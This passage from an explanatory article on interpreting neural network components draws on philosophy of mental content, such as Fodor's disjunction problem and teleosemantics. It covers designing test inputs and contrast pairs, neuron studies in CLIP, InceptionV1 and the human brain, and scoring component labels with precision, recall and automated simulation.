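The objects on the hemisphere, however, were not bugs, so the responses to them were all mistakes if the fibres signal bugs, but all correct if the fibres signal small dark things that move. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content* presents the second reading as a rival hypothesis, in which the eye signals a black spot at a certain place and snapping at black spots happens to get the frog flies. Both readings predict a response to flies and discs, and they differ only over which responses count as errors.

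### Fodor's disjunction problem

The philosopher Jerry Fodor gave this difficulty its best-known name, the disjunction problem, after statements of the form "this or that". Boghossian, in *Naturalizing Content*, explains it with a simple theory on which a mental symbol means whatever reliably causes it. Suppose a symbol means "horse", and it occurs when a person sees a cow at night and takes it for a horse. We want to say that the person made a mistake. But cows seen at night are now among the symbol's causes, so on this theory it means "horse or cow at night", and the person was right. The theory makes error impossible, because it counts the cause of any such error as part of the symbol's meaning.

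A component can also miss, failing to fire on something it represents. *Covariance II* notes that some things that are not cats cause the symbol for "cat", and that some cats don't cause it. If we also adjusted the meaning to exclude misses, a component that fired on every animal but herons would perfectly represent "animals except herons".

For the invented component, the descriptions "animals, with a mistake about cuckoo clocks" and "animals or cuckoo clocks" predict the same activations, so no test input can distinguish them the way "cuckoo clock" distinguishes A from B.

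Not every firing without an animal is a possible mistake, either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of someone who hears "What kind of animal is named 'Fido'?" and thinks of a dog. No dog is present, but the person has not misidentified anything. Similarly, a language model's component might fire after "The vet listened to the heartbeat of the", before the text has mentioned any animal. This could be a sensible prediction of the next word, but a researcher who goes only by the label "animal" would count it as a false alarm.

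Philosophers have mostly replied by looking for a fact beyond the list of causes, such as what the state is for or what the rest of the system does with it. They had brains and organisms in mind, so applying their replies to a neural network is an extrapolation.

### What is the component for?

A mercury thermometer responds to air pressure as well as temperature, but we say it measures temperature because that is its function. The philosopher Fred Dretske proposed that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains that such functions usually come from selection. Hearts, for example, have the function of pumping blood because earlier hearts were selected for doing so. A heart that can't pump still has that function, and in the same way, a state that has the function of indicating horses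 keeps it even if a cow sometimes triggers the state.

In a neural network, training would have to play the role of selection. The component's function would be whatever its firing did during training that helped lower the loss. If firing on birds and horses improved the model's predictions and firing on cuckoo clocks did nothing useful, the response to clocks is a side effect and can be called a mistake. If firing on clocks also improved predictions, "animals" is too narrow a label for the component. To find out, a researcher would need to measure where the component's activation lowered the loss, using the training text and preferably copies of the network saved at different stages of training.

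Fodor objected that there is no principled point at which a creature has finished learning. This doesn't apply to model training, because developers know exactly when they stopped changing the weights, but his other objection does. Suppose a student has learned a symbol for dogs and mistakes a fox for a dog the day after the lessons end. A fox on the last day of lessons would have had the same effect, so we could equally say that the student learned "dog or fox". Appealing to what the teacher intended doesn't settle the question, because it explains one meaning by another. With a language model, there is often no relevant intention to appeal to, because the developers trained it to predict text, not to detect animals.

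The function may also be ambiguous. Dretske discussed ocean bacteria with internal magnets that steer them down towards the low-oxygen mud where they thrive. If someone uses a bar magnet to lead them upwards and they die, it is unclear whether their magnets misrepresented where the mud is or correctly indicated local magnetic north, because past bacteria survived by tracking both. Similarly, if animal words in the training text nearly always refer to animals, firing on animals and firing on animal words would have lowered the loss on the same sentences. The history of training would then do little to help us decide between A and B.

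### What does the rest of the network do with it?

Ruth Millikan's reply starts from the systems that use a representation, which she calls its consumers. In the frog, one consumer is the machinery for catching prey. This machinery fed the frog's ancestors only when there was food where they snapped, so on Millikan's account the signal means "frog food", and a response to a black disc is an error. *Teleosemantics* applies the same reasoning to monkeys that climb trees when they hear one alarm call and look up when they hear another. Climbing a tree is the appropriate response to a leopard, so the first call means that there is a leopard.

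To use this reply, a researcher would have to find the later parts of the network that respond to the component and work out what must be true of the text for their response to help. If those parts make "feathers" and "chirped" more likely, their response helps when the text is about a bird, so firing on a cuckoo clock is a mistake. If they instead use the activation to complete familiar phrases, making "clock" more likely after "cuckoo" and "market" more likely after "bull", it matters only that an animal word has occurred, and the firing is correct under B. To find out which is the case, the researcher would need to run experiments that change the component's activation.

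A thought experiment by Paul Pietroski shows how this reply can go wrong. The kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that occurs in response to red. They enjoy this state, so every morning they climb a hill to see the red sunrise or red flowers. The climb happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads only for that reason. On Millikan's account the brain state means "no snorf here", even though the kimu may never have seen a snorf and would happily join a crowd of them around a red flag. Millikan accepts this consequence, arguing that what a state represents can differ from what causes it.

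For a language model, the benefit during training is always a better prediction of text. Millikan's reply could therefore imply that the component represents "a word to do with animals is likely to come soon" rather than "the text refers to an animal". Someone who claims the latter would have to explain why the benefit depends on the animal and not only on the words that tend to follow.

### Fodor's own answer

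Fodor rejected both kinds of reply and proposed that mistakes depend on correct uses, but not the other way round. Foxes cause the symbol for "dog" only because dogs do. If dogs stopped causing it, foxes would stop too, but dogs could still cause it if foxes stopped.

A researcher could try something like this on a network by training it a little further, so that the component stops responding to real cuckoos, and checking whether it also stops responding to cuckoo clocks. They could then start again from the original network and do the reverse. If removing the response to birds also removes the response to clocks, but not the other way around, the response to clocks looks like an error. If the component responds only to the word "cuckoo", each change should remove both responses, as we would expect from B. But further training can alter much else in the network, so a clear result would be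 hard to get.

Fodor's condition also faces an objection in principle. Electrodes can trigger a brain state whether or not dogs do, and a researcher can likewise set a component's activation by hand. Neither cause depends on animals, so the condition fails unless we can justify excluding such causes.

No reply is generally accepted. In *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, Artiga argues that no existing account solves the problem of indeterminate meaning, and offers another version of the appeal to function. A researcher can report which inputs the component fires on without settling the matter, but needs a standard of correctness to call any of those firings a mistake. That standard can come from outside the network. If a developer uses a component as an alarm for deception, the developer's purpose determines which firings are false alarms, even if those firings help the model predict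 the next word.

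## Test inputs that separate rival interpretations

Test inputs can separate interpretations that predict different responses, such as A, B, C and D for the invented "animal" component, even though they can't show which of a component's responses are mistakes.

### The cuckoo-clock test

The table shows what each interpretation predicts for five inputs, with 1 for firing and 0 for silence.

| Test input | A: refers to an animal | B: contains an animal word | C: refers to a living thing | D: pets and the countryside |
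|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sparrow" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "cuckoo clock" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "oak tree" | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| "it purred and curled up by the fire" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| "a tapeworm in a laboratory sample" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The predictions, read down each column, are 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 for A; 1, 1, 0, 0, 1 for B; 1, 0, 1, 1, 1 for C; and 1, 0, 1, 1, 0 for D. All four patterns differ, so if one of the interpretations is correct and the measurements are reliable, the five results identify it.

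Three inputs would be enough to separate the four interpretations. Only B predicts firing on "cuckoo clock", only D predicts silence on the tapeworm, and "oak tree" separates A from C. The other two guard against errors. If the component is silent on "sparrow", either all four interpretations are wrong or something is wrong with the experiment. The purring sentence tests B a second time, since only B predicts silence on it. A component that is silent on everything because its threshold is too high would therefore not be mistaken for one that fits A.

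Five inputs can produce 32 patterns of results, and the four interpretations predict only four of them. If the component fires on "sparrow" and the tapeworm but on nothing else, it may require both an animal and a word for one. If it fires on everything except "oak tree", it may respond to likenesses of animals as well as to animals. In either case, the researcher should write a fifth interpretation and test it on new inputs rather than choose whichever of the four fits the results best.

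Some patterns are also very similar. A and C differ only on "oak tree", so one misleading result there would turn one pattern into the other. If each result has a 10% chance of being misleading, a researcher who tests one plant has a 10% chance of confusing A with C. If the researcher tests five plants and goes with the majority result, at least three results would have to be misleading, and the chance falls to about 0.9%. This assumes the errors are independent, which they won't be if, for example, all five sentences describe woodland full of birds.

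### The left-to-right trap

In a model that processes text from left to right, "She bought a cuckoo clock" and "She bought a cuckoo chick" produce the same activation at "cuckoo", so firing there is not evidence for B. (BERT, which processes the words on both sides together, doesn't have this problem.)

Researchers can easily make this error by accident because they often summarize a whole text by its highest activation at any token. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* does this to reduce the effect of text length. For the sentence about the clock, the summary would be the activation at "cuckoo" even if the component stopped activating one token later.

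Test inputs avoid this problem when earlier words make an ambiguous word's meaning clear. "Computer mouse", "hot dog" and "construction crane" need no extra context because the clarifying word comes first.

The other remedy is to read the activation later. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) reads language models' activations at the full stop that ends each sentence to test whether SAE features match concepts such as "actor" as the subject of a sentence. The purring sentence also needs a late reading, because an engine can purr and only "curled up by the fire" makes it clear that the text is about an animal.

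If a component is inactive at the full stop after "cuckoo clock", the researcher should check that it is active at the same position in sentences about real birds before drawing any conclusion.

### The wooden bird

"Cuckoo clock" is an imperfect negative example even when the context comes first, because a component that represents animals might respond weakly to the clock's wooden bird. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) describes many weak responses of this kind in CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with captions. For example, a Barack Obama neuron fires more weakly for Michelle Obama, and a "morning" neuron also fires for breakfast.

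Researchers can deal with this by predicting how strong the response will be. Suppose the component's average activation on living cuckoos is 6. The researcher might decide beforehand that A predicts at most 1.5 on cuckoo clocks, that B predicts at least 4.5, and that anything in between favours neither. The researcher can also test kitchen clocks for comparison. If the activation is 1.2 on both kinds of clock, the wooden bird isn't the cause.

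The researcher can also leave out cuckoo clocks, but other negatives have flaws too. A hot dog usually contains meat, and a computer mouse is named for its resemblance to the animal. A construction crane is better, although it is also named after the bird. It is therefore safer to use several negatives with different flaws than to rely on one that seems perfect.

### Contrast pairs

A contrast pair consists of two inputs that are alike in everything except the property under test. Ambiguous words are a good starting point, because the same word appears in both inputs and its length, spelling and frequency can't explain a difference. The rest of the sentence still has to settle the sense, however, and it usually changes the topic as well. Cranes that are birds tend to appear in texts about wetlands, and cranes that are machines in texts about building sites. The researcher can separate sense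 from topic by using every combination:

| Setting | The bird | The machine |
|---|---|---|
| Building site | "On the half-built roof, cleaning its feathers, stood a crane." | "On the half-built roof, bolted to the concrete, stood a crane." |
| Mudflat | "On the mudflat, cleaning its feathers, stood a crane." | "On the mudflat, bolted to a barge, stood a crane." |

A predicts that the component will fire at the word "crane" in both sentences about the bird, B in all four sentences, and D in the two set on the mudflat. C makes the same predictions as A, so the researcher still needs the plants to tell them apart. The component might also respond to "feathers" and stay active for a few words afterwards, so other pairs should use different clues, such as "asleep on one leg".

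The same approach works for the word and its meaning. The table adds invented average activations, each from a group of similar sentences.

| | An animal is meant | No animal is meant |
|---|---|---|
| Animal word | A mouse in a barn: 5.0 | A computer mouse: 1.2 |
| No animal word | "It purred and curled up by the fire": 4.2 | "It hummed and warmed up by the wall": 0.4 |

To measure the effect of meaning, the researcher subtracts the right column from the left in each row and averages the results: (3.8 + 3.8) / 2 = 3.8. Subtracting the bottom row from the top in each column gives the effect of the word: (0.8 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.8. This component mostly tracks meaning, with a small extra response to the word. If only the top left cell were high, neither A nor B would be correct, and the component would seem to respond strongly only when an animal and a word for one are both present.

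The bottom row is the hardest to write. A description without an animal word has to be clear enough for the model to identify what it describes, and the researcher can check this by seeing whether the model continues the purring sentence with something about a cat. The two descriptions should also be about equally long and use equally common words, because a component may respond to rare words or long sentences whatever they are about.

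Words from other languages can also help separate spelling from meaning. French "moineau" means sparrow but looks nothing like the English word, so a component that only recognizes the English spelling should not respond to it. "Chat" means a cat in French and a conversation in English, so the same spelling can be tested with and without the animal meaning. Researchers have to decide before the test whether B covers foreign words. A component may also fail to respond because the model as a whole doesn't connect the foreign word with its meaning. Goh and colleagues found a "positivity" neuron in CLIP that responds to pictures of the words "Merci", "Danke" and "Gracias", but they found no case where CLIP connected a word in a non-Latin script with its meaning.

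Each cell needs several items because a component can react to details that no interpretation mentions. The clearest examples come from image models.

### Drawings of curves

Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (*Curve Detectors*, 2020) studied ten neurons in one layer of InceptionV1 that seem to detect curves, each at a different angle. Many of the photographs that most strongly activated one of them, neuron 379, showed clocks, so it was plausible that the neuron detected clocks instead. Testing it on more photographs of clocks would not have separated the two interpretations, because such photographs fit both.

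Cammarata and colleagues used a computer to draw plain curves, varying their angle and how tightly they bent. Some of these drawings produced activations 24 standard deviations above the neuron's average on photographs. A bare arc has no hands, numbers or face, so this result is strong evidence against the "clock" interpretation. The neuron's response also changed little with colour or with whether the shape was filled in.

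Another rival interpretation is that the neuron responds to any shape with edges at a suitable angle. Drawings of corners, each made of two straight lines, tested this. The neuron responded when either line ran in the right direction, and it responded most to the corners that looked most like its preferred curve. Its strongest response rose with each step in rounding the corners into arcs. These results favour the "curve" interpretation, but they also show that the preference is a matter of degree, since the neuron responds a little to straight edges in a narrow range of angles.

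Barely visible changes to a drawing sometimes moved the activation by several standard deviations. If a researcher tests only one curve and one corner, the difference in activation could easily come from small details of the drawings rather than from the curve and the corner.

Cammarata and colleagues also distinguish three easily confused claims: that curves themselves activate the neuron, rather than something that appears with them; that the neuron responds to many kinds of curve; and that it has no second function. The drawings are good evidence for the first two claims but much weaker evidence for the third, because nobody can draw every possible shape. Olah and colleagues accept that some other, rare stimulus might also activate these neurons.

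The choice of test inputs can decide how a neuron is labelled. In tests with drawings, neuron 406 in the next layer looked like a detector for upward-facing curves, with puzzling extra responses at two other angles. Photographs showed that it responds to the rims of cups and pans seen at a slant. Cammarata and colleagues prefer to call it a detector of tilted circles, and they say that choosing the label takes judgement.

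*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024), by other researchers, used the same drawings and found SAE features that respond to curves at angles the ten neurons miss. A good set of test inputs can be reused on new components, provided that nobody has used it to choose those components' labels.

### Photographs, drawings and names

Neuroscientists tested cells in the human brain with a similar mixture of inputs long before CLIP existed. Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005), in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, recorded from eight people with epilepsy whose doctors had implanted electrodes to find the source of their seizures. In a first session, each person saw about 94 pictures of famous people, animals, objects and buildings. In a later session, the researchers showed three to eight versions of each picture that had produced a response,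 so they tested each guess about what a cell responded to on new inputs.

The electrodes recorded from 993 units, each a single cell or a small group of cells whose signals could not be separated. Of these, 132 responded to at least one picture, and 51 responded consistently to different pictures of the same person, animal, building or object. Five of the 51 responded to particular animals, such as spiders, seals or horses.

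One cell responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, to a drawing of her and to her written name, but not to other drawings or names. The response to the drawing counts against the idea that the cell responds to some detail of photographs, and the response to the name counts against any explanation based on her appearance. The cell also responded to pictures of Berry dressed as Catwoman, a role she had played. It did not respond to other images of Catwoman, so the costume probably does not explain the response, though Quian Quiroga and colleagues mention this result without showing the data.

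A group of cells in another patient responded to the Sydney Opera House and also to the Baha'i Temple. The patient had mistaken the temple for the opera house, so the second response was not a false alarm. Researchers who study networks can similarly check how the model identifies the input.

The researchers included written names in 18 of their 21 test sessions, and only 8 of the 132 responsive units responded selectively to both a person and that person's name. A later study, *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*, found 314 units that responded to exactly one picture, of which 86 also responded to the matching written name. It uses the term "concept cell" only for those 86, which could not have been distinguished from the other 228 using pictures alone.

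Quian Quiroga and colleagues had only about half an hour per session, so they could show only a tiny share of the things a cell might respond to. They argued that finding an effective picture so quickly suggests that each cell responds to other things as well. Their most famous cell fired on seven different photographs of Jennifer Aniston, but according to *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition*, it also responded to Lisa Kudrow, who appeared with Aniston in the television series *Friends*. Showing more photographs of Aniston can't distinguish a cell that represents "Jennifer Aniston" from one that represents "the cast of *Friends*", because the photographs fit both interpretations.

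A component may also respond to things associated with the concept in its label. *Single Neuron Coding of Identity in the Human Hippocampal Formation* estimates that a cell that responds to one person has about a 4% chance of responding to a closely associated person and less than a 1% chance of responding to an unrelated one. Unrelated people are therefore a weak test of whether a cell responds only to the person named in its label. The best test inputs are that person's colleagues and relatives, and for the label "sparrow" they would be nests, feathers and birdsong.

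### An apple labelled "iPod"

Goh and colleagues modelled their tests of CLIP on these experiments. One CLIP neuron responds to photographs of Spider-Man, comic-book drawings of him, real spiders and a picture of the word "spider", which shows that it doesn't depend on one visual form. They compared it with an InceptionV1 neuron that responds to photographs of faces but not noticeably to drawings of faces or to text.

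It doesn't establish the label "Spider-Man", however. The neuron responds to spiders and the word "spider", which fits an interpretation like B, on which it responds to anything that shares the name. It also responds to other heroes and villains from the Spider-Man comics, which fits an interpretation like D, on which it responds to a topic. Goh and colleagues favour an interpretation like D. They think of these neurons as visual versions of topic features, and warn that calling them "concept neurons" might encourage people to read too much into them.

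They also found some evidence for interpretations based on spelling. One neuron responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip. They suspect such neurons join concepts because of a superficial overlap, but have not ruled out coincidence.

"Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks" tested a neuron that responds to Donald Trump with something close to a set of contrast pairs. The test used photographs of eleven public figures, found by searching for each one "giving a speech at a microphone", and left out those without a clear view of the face. The microphone and the pose were roughly the same for everyone, so they couldn't explain why the neuron fired most for Trump. It also fired, more weakly, for close colleagues such as Mike Pence. As with the cell that responded to Kudrow, a list of unrelated people would have made the neuron look more selective than it is.

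Because so many CLIP neurons respond to written words, the researchers also tried images in which the word doesn't match the object, which is the image equivalent of varying a word independently of its meaning. The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans* describes the best-known case, in which CLIP identifies an apple as an iPod when someone sticks a handwritten note saying "iPod" on it.

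To measure how often this happens, Goh and colleagues printed a word eight times over each of 1,000 photographs, covering about 7% to 8% of the picture. CLIP classified 95.4% of the photographs as waste containers when the word was "trash", but only 46.5% as Siamese cats when it was "meow". Someone who tried only "trash" would have greatly overestimated the effect of writing in general.

These figures describe the output of the whole model, so they aren't enough to identify which neuron was responsible. OpenAI links one case to a "finance" neuron, which responds both to piggy banks and to the characters "$$$". Adding those characters to a picture of a dog can lead CLIP to classify it as a piggy bank.

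### Contrasts in language models

Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, built pairs of sentences that share a word with several senses, such as "space", which can mean the place where astronauts float or the gap between somebody's teeth. The word has different senses in 556 of the pairs and the same sense in another 556. They ran the sentences through GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, and checked which sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature was most active at the word. Ideally, the strongest feature differs between the two sentences only when the word's sense does.

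Same-sense pairs are essential for separating the effect of sense from that of topic. When "space" appears in one sentence about astronauts and another about teeth, the sentences differ in both sense and topic, so either could change the strongest feature. Minegishi and colleagues count "an open space in the jungle" and the space between somebody's teeth as the same sense, although the topics differ. If the strongest feature changed just as often in such pairs, the difference in sense would not explain the change.

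In "The space between his teeth", the clue to the meaning of "space" comes after the word, so a model that reads left to right has not seen the clue when it processes "space". To avoid this problem, they put each sentence and its target word into a fixed frame and read the activation at the target word in the frame. This works as long as that word comes after the example sentence.

Features from later layers separated the senses better. A component from an early layer might therefore behave as B predicts because the model has not yet separated the senses, even if a related component in a later layer behaves as A predicts. An interpretation can't be tested properly unless it specifies the layer. Minegishi and colleagues also found that two newer types of SAE, designed to copy activations more accurately with fewer features, did worse than the standard type on the study's combined score, so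 an SAE that reproduces activations well may not separate meanings well.

The study evaluates whole SAEs and provides little evidence about any particular label. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* tests one label, "reasoning", and in effect varies the word and the meaning independently. The researchers compared text containing step-by-step reasoning with other text and picked the 100 features whose activations differed most. They repeated this for 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset.

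The researchers tested whether these features were responding only to cue words such as "wait" and "therefore" by inserting a few of each feature's most strongly activating tokens into text without reasoning. Between 45% and 90% of the features then activated, depending on the combination. For each remaining feature, they had a language model write passages that activated the feature without containing reasoning, and paraphrases of reasoning that didn't activate it. No feature passed every test.

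The percentages may be a little high, because the researchers tried several ways of inserting the tokens and classified each feature by the one with the strongest effect. They also measured the rise in activation relative to its spread, so a feature could count as driven by tokens even if its activation stayed well below the level that real reasoning produces. The paraphrases don't have this weakness, because they keep the reasoning and the feature still stops firing.

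The paper also suggests why SAE features may tend to follow single words. In a simplified model, the penalty used in training an SAE reduces each activation by a fixed amount and sets any activation smaller than that amount to zero. If the amount is 0.5, a constant cue such as "wait", with a strength of 3, keeps 2.5. The varied wording of the reasoning may be just as strong overall, but if it is spread over 100 directions, each has a typical strength of only 0.3, and about nine in ten are set to zero. The researchers offer this as motivation for their tests, not as a description of real SAE training, but it is still a reason to test interpretations like B early when the component is an SAE feature.

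A contrast between groups of sentences gives only preliminary evidence if the groups are small or poorly matched. *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) searched 16,384 SAE features for ones that respond to particular kinds of statement, such as paradoxes. One feature fired on 9% of the paradoxes and on no other kind of statement. With only 85 sentences in total, 9% of one kind is a handful at most, and a shared phrase could explain the result. The paper used the same sentences to choose the features and to display them, and it calls the features candidates rather than detectors. The next step would be to test the feature on new paradoxes without the shared phrase and on ordinary sentences with it.

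### Neurons that respond to something missing

Every test so far is based on the assumption that a component fires because something is present. In *What is Missing?*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) study neurons that also depend on something being absent. They define a neuron as encoding the absence of a concept if adding the concept to an input lowers the neuron's activation. Such a neuron can have a positive connection from a detector for one thing and a negative connection from a detector for another, so that it fires when the first thing is present and the second is not.

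You can't find the second half of this rule by looking at the strongest-activating examples, because the thing that must be absent appears in none of them. Hesse and colleagues looked for the image patches that activated each neuron least. For each neuron, they pasted one of these patches into a corner of each of the 100 images that activated it most. In VGG19, an image classifier, the average activation fell from 2.98 to 0.94.

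Any pasted patch makes a photograph look unnatural, which might lower the activation by itself. The researchers therefore also pasted in random patches, and the average fell only to 2.68. Two other image classifiers showed the same pattern, though the gap was smaller in one. The researchers also examined what the patches contained and found that neurons that respond to one breed of dog often seem to be suppressed by features of similar breeds. For instance, a neuron that helps identify border collies may fire less when part of a Leonberger is visible.

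The pasting experiment shows that a patch suppresses the neuron, but finding out which feature of the patch does so requires contrast pairs. A patch of a Leonberger contains a snout, brown fur and a particular texture, any of which could be responsible.

Hesse and colleagues tested only image models and left language models to future work. Similar components in language models, if they exist, would complicate the cuckoo-clock test. Suppose the invented component is silent at "cuckoo" in "Of all the clocks in the shop, she chose the cuckoo clock". A predicts this, because the text doesn't refer to an animal. But the component might instead fire on any animal word unless the text mentions machinery, in which case "clocks" would have suppressed it. A sentence with a real bird and clocks would separate the two interpretations: "Behind the clocks in the shop window, feeding its young, sat a sparrow."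 A predicts firing at "sparrow", and the suppression interpretation predicts silence.

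## Scoring a label on many inputs

A few well-chosen phrases can show that a component responds to animals rather than to animal words. A developer who wants to use the component as an alarm also needs to know how often it misses animals in ordinary text and how often it fires when no animal is mentioned.

### Precision, recall and rare concepts

A component's precision is the share of the inputs it fires on that contain the concept, so low precision means many false alarms. Its recall is the share of the inputs containing the concept that it fires on, so low recall means many misses.

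A hypothetical collection of 1,000,000 words contains 10,000 that refer to an animal. The invented component fires on 90% of those words and 2% of the rest.

| | Refers to an animal | Does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component fires | 9,000 | 19,800 | 28,800 |
| Component is silent | 1,000 | 970,200 | 971,200 |

Recall is 90%, but precision is only 9,000 / 28,800, or 31%. The other words outnumber the animal words by 99 to 1, so even a 2% false-alarm rate makes more than two thirds of the firings false alarms. The twenty strongest activations could still all be on animal words.

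If b is the share of inputs that contain the concept, r the recall and f the false-alarm rate, then

precision = r·b / (r·b + f·(1 − b))

On a test set where half the words refer to animals, the same component would have a precision of 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.01), or 98%. A precision figure therefore means little unless the researcher also states how common the concept was in the test set.

A higher threshold usually raises precision and lowers recall. If at a higher threshold the component fired on only 60% of animal words and 0.1% of the rest, precision would rise to 6,000 / 6,990, or 86%. Researchers often combine precision and recall into an F1 score, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which would rise here from 0.46 to 0.71. The lower threshold might still be better for an alarm if somebody can check every alert and a miss would be serious.

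Two other common measures, accuracy and specificity, can make a component look much better than it is when the concept is rare. Accuracy is the share of all words the component gets right. It is 97.9% at the original threshold, but a component that never fired would score 99%. Specificity is the share of inputs without the concept on which the component does not fire. It is 98% here, and anyone who mistook it for precision would greatly overrate the component.

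Papers differ on which measure they call "precision" and which they call "recall". *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* treats the label as a prediction of when the neuron fires, so its "precision" is the share of inputs fitting the label on which the neuron fires. If the neuron is instead treated as a detector of inputs that fit the label, that share is its recall. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) use the terms in the first way in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, but the same three researchers use them in the second way in a later paper, *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025).

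A researcher can estimate precision by drawing a few hundred firings at random, weak ones included, and judging each one. Recall takes more work, because the researcher has to find animal words without the component's help, and only one word in a hundred is an animal word. Yan and colleagues calculate how far off such an estimate can be. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, the measured share is within

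√( ln(2/δ) / 2n )

of the true one, where n counts only the inputs that matter for the measure. For recall, those are the inputs that contain the concept. A random draw of 10,000 words contains about 100 animal words, which gives a margin of 14 percentage points at 95% confidence. For a concept a tenth as common, n is about 10 and the margin is 43 points, too wide to be of use.

The margin must also be wider when the researcher picks the best-scoring label from a long list, since some labels will score well by luck. With 1,000 candidates, dividing δ by 1,000 widens the margin from 14 points to 23. The typical error is smaller than these bounds, but they assume that the inputs are an independent random sample of the kind of text the researcher cares about.

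### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

SAEs can have millions of features, too many for people to judge. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) describes a pipeline in which language models write and score the labels. The pipeline records a feature's activations over 10 million tokens of text. A model then reads 40 excerpts of 32 tokens each, with the tokens on which the feature fires emphasized and their activation strengths listed, and writes a label. Paulo and colleagues estimate that labelling a million features costs $200.

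The choice of excerpts affects the label. When the model was given only the excerpts with the strongest activations, it often wrote concise labels that didn't cover weaker activations. Using excerpts from each tenth of the activation range sometimes led to labels that were too broad to be useful.

To score a label, another model gets the label and some text but not the activations. In simulation scoring, which Bills and colleagues introduced in 2023, this model predicts the activation at every token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and true values. In an invented example, the sentence "The old sparrow sat on the hay" has true activations of 0, 0, 6, 0, 0, 0 and 2. Given the label "animals", the model might predict 0, 0, 8, 0, 0, 0 and 0, for a correlation of 0.94. Predicting 8 for "sparrow" instead of 6 doesn't lower the score, because correlation ignores scale, and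 missing the activation on "hay" lowers it only slightly because that activation is weak.

Detection is a simpler task than simulation. The scoring model reads whole excerpts and decides which of them activate the feature, but doesn't have to identify where. In fuzzing, each excerpt has some tokens marked, and the model decides whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the feature. Paulo and colleagues argue that such yes-or-no questions suit SAE features because these are inactive on more than 99.99% of excerpts, so a label's accuracy depends mostly on how well it predicts whether the feature activates at all. Both methods also take less compute than simulation.

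Paulo and colleagues recommend using detection and fuzzing together, because a label can name the right tokens but the wrong contexts. Suppose a feature fires on "crane" only when the crane is a bird, but its label is "the word 'crane'". In fuzzing, the scoring model will correctly accept the marks on "crane" in sentences about birds. In detection, it will wrongly predict that the feature fires on sentences about construction cranes, if the test includes any.

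### Easy and hard negatives

Many scoring tests would not include any. Simulation scoring usually combines the excerpts with the highest activations and a few random ones, since using hundreds of excerpts per feature would be expensive. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* gives an example of an error that this hides. A neuron fires on "2000" but not on "2001", and its label is "year 2000 and 2001". The test has five excerpts with top activations, which all contain "2000", and five random ones. The error can show up only if a random excerpt mentions 2001. If a share p of all excerpts do, the chance of finding at least one among the five is

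1 − (1 − p)⁵ ≈ 5p

If p is 0.1%, the chance is 0.5%, so this half-wrong label could get a perfect score about 99.5% of the time.

Random excerpts are easy negatives because most have nothing to do with the label, so any label on roughly the right topic correctly predicts that the component won't activate on them. Hard negatives are close to what the label describes, such as "cuckoo clock" for the label "animal".

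The difference can be large. Suppose the invented component follows interpretation A exactly (the text refers to an animal), and a scoring model has to sort 100 excerpts on which the component fires from 100 on which it doesn't. All of the first 100 contain an animal word. If the other 100 are random, perhaps two of them contain an animal word in another sense. A model using B (the text contains an animal word in any sense) would then sort 198 of the 200 correctly, or 99%, compared with 100% for a model using A. If half of the other 100 were about computer mice and bull markets, the model using B would sort only 150 correctly, or 75%, while the model using A would still get 100%.

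Scores on hard negatives don't estimate how a component performs in ordinary text, where inputs such as mentions of cuckoo clocks are rare. A researcher therefore needs separate results for a random sample and for each group of hard negatives.

### GPT-4's labels for neurons in GPT-2 XL

Bills and colleagues used GPT-4 to label about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019. About 1,700 of the labels had a simulation score of at least 0.8. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* tested 300 of these, chosen at random, on new sentences.

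To find misses, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit each label and write a sentence around each one. To find false alarms, they searched a large collection of text for passages that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 decide whether the activating words fit the label. They checked the resulting sentences by hand and found more than 95% valid.

On average, a neuron fired on 64% of the inputs that fit its label, and 50% of the inputs it fired on fit the label. The mean F1 score was 0.56. Labels paired with random neurons scored 0, so GPT-4's labels contained some information about their neurons. But all 300 labels had simulation scores between 0.8 and 1, which supposedly put them among the best, and within this group a higher simulation score didn't predict a higher F1 score (the correlation was −0.1). The narrow range of simulation scores would weaken any correlation, but it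 doesn't explain why the F1 scores were so low.

The errors often suggest a better label. One neuron labelled "days of the week" also fired on "Google" and "Facebook" after the word "on", and it missed days that did not follow "on". It may respond to a type of phrase more than to days. Another neuron had a label about small or minor changes. The researchers wrote contrast pairs, such as "a minor turning point" and "a major turning point", and the neuron responded about equally to both. They inspected 100 labels with false alarms, and for at least six, the neuron also fired on the opposite of the labelled concept. Most false alarms involved an unrelated concept, as expected of polysemantic neurons.

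They also tried combining neurons with similar labels. A probe trained on 16 such neurons reached an F1 score of 0.73, but a probe trained on 16 random neurons reached 0.69, so choosing neurons by their labels improved the score only slightly.

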